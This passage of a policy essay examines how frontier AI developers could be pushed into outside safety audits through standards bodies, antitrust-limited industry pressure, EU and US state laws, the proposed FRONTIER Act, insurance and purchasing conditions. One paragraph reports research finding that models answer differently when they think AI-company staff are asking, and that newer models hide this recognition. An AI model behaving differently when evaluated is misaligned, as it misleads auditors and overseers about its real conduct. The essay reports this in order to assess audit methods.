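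A fairly small benefit can be enough to bring in a reluctant developer. In the earlier example of five developers, the riskiest one refused an assessment because it would lose 6 and gain only 4.8. It would accept if the standards body required the assessment for membership and membership were worth more than 1.2 to it. If delay and exposed secrets raised the loss to 20, membership would have to be worth more than 15.2. The body's founders could offer early warning of newly discovered attacks or access to shared tests, but it is not obvious what they could offer that a company as large as Amazon would miss.

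Meta may be the hardest large American developer to bring in. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body and drafted the much looser accord about two weeks later (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A cynical reading is that he offered a weak promise to head off a stronger one, though Meta could fairly reply that three of its competitors were about to write rules for everyone.

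The two schemes may yet merge. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, could let the leading companies set up a body to write safety and security standards. His permission would give the body some political standing, but it would still need a law, or something very like one, to have the power over developers that FINRA has over brokers.

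### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has an association for this kind of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It does not inspect or rate its members, and it leaves the terms of any outside assessment to each developer.

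Faisal reports that the task force and the six signatories will now communicate through the Forum. This is a slightly odd channel because, unless the membership has changed since 2024, the Forum includes the two companies that declined to sign the accord, Microsoft and Amazon, and excludes two that signed it, SpaceX and Nvidia. The arrangement might let Microsoft and Amazon take part quietly, but they could also hear everything the task force tells the signatories without promising anything.

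The Forum could become something like INPO if its members wanted it to, because it has staff, an agreement for sharing sensitive information and most of the leading American developers. The members would have to let it inspect their companies and compare the results. Companies that argue with METR, a small non-profit, over what it may publish would probably resist inspection by an association that their competitors help to run.

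### How far can developers push a laggard?

American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree with one another. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

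The lawsuit is about slowing down, which would make customers wait longer for better products. Pressing a competitor to accept an audit is different because an audit need not delay anything. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against any harm to competition, and a standard that helps buyers tell careful companies from careless ones has an obvious benefit. But that defence weakens as the pressure on the competitor increases.

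| What the other developers might do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby together for compulsory audits | Low | The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961 |
| Publish their own audits and point out who has none | Low, if each acts alone and tells the truth | No agreement between competitors |
| Write a shared audit standard open to every developer | Moderate | Lawful if fair, but the authors may favour themselves |
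| Agree to hold back models until testers have finished | Higher | Customers wait longer, much as the September lawsuit alleges |
| Agree not to deal with a developer that has no audit | High | A group boycott |

Meta may object to rules that its rivals write, and companies have used industry standards against competitors before. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a safety association was about to approve plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and the proposal narrowly failed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust exemption for lobbying did not protect the steel companies.

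Boycotts are even riskier. Radiant Burners made gas heaters that failed to win the American Gas Association's seal of approval. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors had influenced them, and that gas companies would not supply gas to heaters without the seal. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the case go ahead. An agreement among cloud providers to refuse computing power to any developer without a certified audit would look similar, especially because Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power and also build models.

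Good intentions are a poor defence for competitors who break antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, saying in effect that Congress, not a group of competitors, should decide when competition is too dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making much the same argument.

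The federal government seems unlikely to sue over the accord itself. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, is one of the task force's leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*) and attended the December meeting with the companies. But his involvement does not give the companies immunity. Customers and state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and a customer who wins can collect three times the damage.

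Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably give companies enough legal protection to set a shared audit standard or to help pay for a reluctant developer's first audit. It would give them little protection for a boycott, which would carry the largest legal risk but would also be the measure most likely to move a developer that had ignored all the others.

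## Would laws, insurers or large customers reach the developers that stay out?

Laws could reach the big companies that have mostly avoided outside assessment, such as xAI, but would largely not apply to a laboratory that sells nothing. In the United States, only Illinois has ordered frontier developers to undergo regular audits of their safety practices, and that requirement starts in 2028. Insurers and large customers can act without a legislature, but they have no leverage over a developer that wants neither insurance nor sales.

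### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models released in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It adds duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require the evaluators to be outsiders.

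Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of such a search. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offered unattractive terms might get no replies and still have kept its promise.

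Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about evaluators. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

Signing has been a poor guide to whether developers publicly report outside testing. Mistral and xAI both signed, but Mistral had no public record of outside tests by June 2026, and xAI named no independent evaluator for Grok 4.1. Meta didn't sign, yet eight outside firms worked on its Muse Spark model. Signatories send their detailed reports to the European Commission, so Mistral and xAI may have arranged tests without disclosing them publicly.

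Meta still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be around $6 billion.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, when it suspects serious risk or can't get enough information from the developer. The developer can't refuse, as it could under a voluntary scheme. But the Commission has to choose to use this power, and a developer can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. The Act also mostly exempts models that a company uses only for its own research.

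### Being audited, or just saying whether you were

The American state laws are easy to confuse because they share most of their wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three main ones, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three apply their heaviest duties to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with affiliated companies, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

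California and New York require such a developer to publish a safety framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also summarise, for each new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Campaigners wanted compulsory audits in both states, but neither final law requires them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

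Illinois copied the disclosure rules and added an audit requirement. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as part of a broader move from transparency to verification.

| Measure | Must the developer undergo an audit? | Must it disclose outsiders' role? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | From January 2027 |
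| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Yes | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, every year, with continuing assessment for the largest | Yes | Not law |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make auditors read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though the company pays the auditor's fee. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but can redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The state's attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy.

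The bigger limitation is that the auditor checks each developer against a framework the developer wrote itself. The law requires the developer to cover ten subjects in its framework, such as the security of unreleased models, and to follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has complied. Suppose Alder commits to one simple test for dangerous biology before each release, and Birch commits to 50 demanding ones. If Alder runs its test and Birch runs 49, the auditor would have to report a shortfall at Birch and none at Alder. A developer that wanted a clean report could therefore promise less.

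Enforcement is also fairly light. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the first-violation maximum is more than the roughly $600,000 a basic audit might cost, so a company with nothing to hide would save money by complying. A company that expected an audit to uncover a very expensive problem might prefer the fine, though few well-known companies would want to defy the law so openly.

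SB 315 would probably reach xAI, because the revenue of its parent, SpaceX, counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold. It might miss DeepSeek. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations used in training as six times the number of parameters in use at once times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly a thirtieth of the Illinois threshold. Newer DeepSeek models have probably used more computing power, but an efficient developer can come close to the frontier and still be well below a threshold based on calculations.

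The other state measures mostly prepare for audits that are not yet required. In California, SB 813 sets up a process for writing standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, explains that AB 1405 also bars unregistered auditors from conducting AI audits. CIO Dive notes that companies can currently choose whether to seek independent testing. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

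Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that California also has a narrower audit requirement, signed into law in September, under which operators of companion chatbots must undergo outside audits of child safety. They also report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeds, it will impose outside checks on one company without a general law, but states can hardly use that method against a developer whose failures nobody has discovered.

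### Which federal bill did the Senate block?

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). This was a different bill from the one OpenAI had backed two weeks earlier. A single objection is enough to block a request for unanimous consent, so the episode is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote.

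OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Five days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules that included independent assessment and pre-release evaluations of models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

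LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Senators were also negotiating a third proposal, which would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

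### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of assessment. The lower one would apply to any frontier developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. These developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, but the government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

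The upper level applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending. These developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including those for models they use only internally. Alder's single biology test might pass a yearly audit if the minimum requirements were loose, but a competent verifier would reject it.

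The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice. That would give it a good incentive to be strict, one that Anthropic's current evaluators don't have. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that refused an audit for a year might owe $365 million.

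The bill's weak point is that the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the government first licenses one with room for a new client, so if it never licenses any, the duty never begins. A new Commerce official would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, as well as the minimum requirements for frameworks and several other regulations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would do this work.

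The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among them. If the federal office worked well, large developers would face one stronger regime instead of three state ones. If it didn't, only the yearly federal audit would remain, and Illinois could no longer rely on its own audit.

Both levels of assessment depend on revenue as well as spending. Safe Superintelligence could therefore spend $10 billion training a model and need no audit if it sold almost nothing. The Commerce Secretary could suspend its work in an emergency, as with any frontier developer, but would first have to learn about the danger. The bill would require the company to report incidents such as a loss of control, but this helps only if its staff notice them and report them honestly.

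### How insurers could price an audit

An insurer could give audited developers a discount or more cover, or refuse to insure developers without an audit. Either approach might have changed the decision of the riskiest developer in the earlier example of five, which refused an assessment that cost 6 because halving its 10% chance of an incident was worth only 4.8 to it.

Suppose an incident also leaves the developer at fault owing 100 to the victims, and all five are insured against such claims.

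| How the riskiest developer covers claims | What it saves on claims or premiums by halving its risk | Total gain | Does it accept an assessment that costs 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same premium for all five | 1 | 5.8 | No |
| Premium based on its own assessed risk | 5 | 9.8 | Yes |
| No insurance, and it can pay in full | 5 | 9.8 | Yes |
| No insurance, and it can pay only 20 | 1 | 5.8 | No |

Insurers that ignore audits can thus leave a developer with less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Insurance could do the most good in the last row's case, where a company would go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims. Such a company wouldn't pay for most of the harm it might cause, but an insurer with enough money would, and so would want to know how likely that harm was.

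For this to work, the insurer has to estimate the risk. Insurers usually rely on past claims, but frontier AI has few. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a fair premium is $10 million a year when the yearly odds are one in 1,000, and $100 million when they are one in 100. An insurer could hardly use a basic audit to tell a developer with the lower risk from one with the higher risk.

Losses from AI could also happen all at once, because one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. House fires, by contrast, rarely destroy thousands of insured homes in the same week. An insurer that can't spread or estimate a risk has good reason to exclude it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about such exclusions quickly, whichever way they decide, so that everyone knows what policies cover.

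Insurance contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether any frontier developer's premium already depends on a safety audit. The closest public example is AIUC, the firm behind the quarterly tests of AI agents that Desai describes, which combines audits with insurance. But its product is for particular agents and wouldn't require anyone to examine what a frontier developer does in its own laboratory.

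Insurers would also miss the richest developers and those with no customers. Google and Meta are rich enough to pay most claims themselves. Few people are likely to sue a developer with no customers, and no general rule requires it to insure against harm to strangers. Governments could change this by making insurance compulsory, as most do for car drivers, but first they would need insurers willing to offer it.

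### What large customers could demand

A large customer can make an audit a condition of sale without waiting for a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this, with the strictest conditions in fields such as health and defence. They also want public buyers to require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. That requirement would give developers a reason to seek the cover that some insurers now refuse to sell.

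Governments could reach at least one reluctant developer by requiring audits in their contracts. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A $600,000 audit would have cost 0.3% of that maximum. States could also require audits in their contracts even if the FRONTIER Act overrode their audit laws, because the bill would not change their purchasing rules.

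But a government may care about other things more than whether its suppliers are audited. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes how the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the Defense Department's demand to use the company's systems without restrictions. Anthropic's openness to assessors did not prevent this, so another supplier might reasonably conclude that refusing a Pentagon demand is riskier than having no auditor.

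Most business customers are small compared with their supplier. A single hospital can't make OpenAI open its records, and if OpenAI's model is the best one available, the hospital may buy it anyway. A group of hospitals or a large bank would have more influence, but would still need to specify what kind of audit it wanted. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy it with a certificate about network security.

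Purchasing conditions affect developers roughly in proportion to how much they sell to organisations, so such conditions would have little effect on Meta and none on Safe Superintelligence. A company that downloads an open-weight model from DeepSeek doesn't sign a purchase contract in which it could require an audit. A government could forbid its own departments to use unaudited models, but DeepSeek would lose no revenue from departments that had been using its model for free.

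### Do compulsory audits favour large firms?

The cost of an audit is a weak reason to expect this, at least under the current thresholds. A $600,000 audit would cost a developer that just meets Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.12% of its revenue. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's lower level might take in just $17 million a year, so the same audit would cost it about 3.6% of revenue. But that company would also be spending an average of more than $300 million a year on AI, so the audit would be a small addition to its expenses.

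The timetable is a bigger threat to newcomers. After January 2028, a company that crosses the Illinois threshold gets 90 days to hire an auditor. If good auditors are scarce, its larger competitors may already have booked them. Big developers are also helping to write the standards and could easily choose methods that suit their own systems. The first problem calls for a longer grace period, and the second calls for outsiders on the standards committees. Neither is a reason to exempt a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on frontier models.

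### Would the law freeze weak methods?

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed on what these are for frontier AI, and the existing tests have serious flaws. An August report by the non-profit Transluce, described by Krywko, found that models behave differently depending on who they think is talking to them. The average effect was small, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when people were presented as employees of an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

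A law that made today's tests compulsory could therefore do harm by giving official approval to misleading results. But neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill names particular tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and could lose their licence if those methods became obsolete. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body, like the one that supervises American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

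This flexibility could weaken audits. If the law doesn't specify good methods, an auditor can choose cheap ones, and a company that pays its auditor may prefer them. An Illinois audit could easily become a review of paperwork, because it is much easier to check whether a developer published its framework on time than whether the framework makes anyone safer. Weak audits seem a greater risk than rigid ones, particularly in the first few years.

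### Are there enough auditors?

There are probably enough specialists for basic audits, but not for demanding ones. Brundage and colleagues guess that a few hundred people work in the field. If the Illinois law covers ten developers and each audit takes eight specialists three months, the audits would need the equivalent of 20 people working full-time for a year. If seven developers each need 30 specialists year-round for the continuing assessment in the FRONTIER Act, that would take 210 people, which could be most of the field.

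Auditors also need the right qualifications. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that developed the model, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Latham & Watkins warn that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. California's register could make the shortage worse for a while if good evaluators are slow to join it.

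Lawmakers have allowed for the shortage of auditors to some extent. MultiState points out that Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to train people, and the FRONTIER Act delays its requirement until a licensed verifier can take on new work. A fixed start date also encourages people to enter the profession, because they can expect to have clients. If lawmakers wait for enough auditors before making audits compulsory, the profession may never grow large enough.

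### Who remains outside?

These measures would cover most of the leading American developers if the FRONTIER Act passed, and several of them from 2028 even if it didn't. Some developers fall into more than one of the remaining gaps. DeepSeek is foreign, publishes its weights and may be below some thresholds, and Safe Superintelligence has little revenue and uses its models only internally.

| Who remains outside | Why | What might still reach them |
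|---|---|---|
| Foreign developers | American officials would struggle to collect fines abroad, and insurers and customers at home may not ask for audits | The EU's AI Act, if they release models there |
| Open-weight releases | Users need no contract, and nobody can recall the copies | An audit of the developer before release, if it is large enough |
| Systems used only internally | The EU's rules mostly start at release, and there is no customer to set conditions | Illinois's audits and three-monthly risk summaries, for large developers only |
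| Firms below the thresholds | They have too little revenue, or train with too few calculations | Incident reporting, if they train with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
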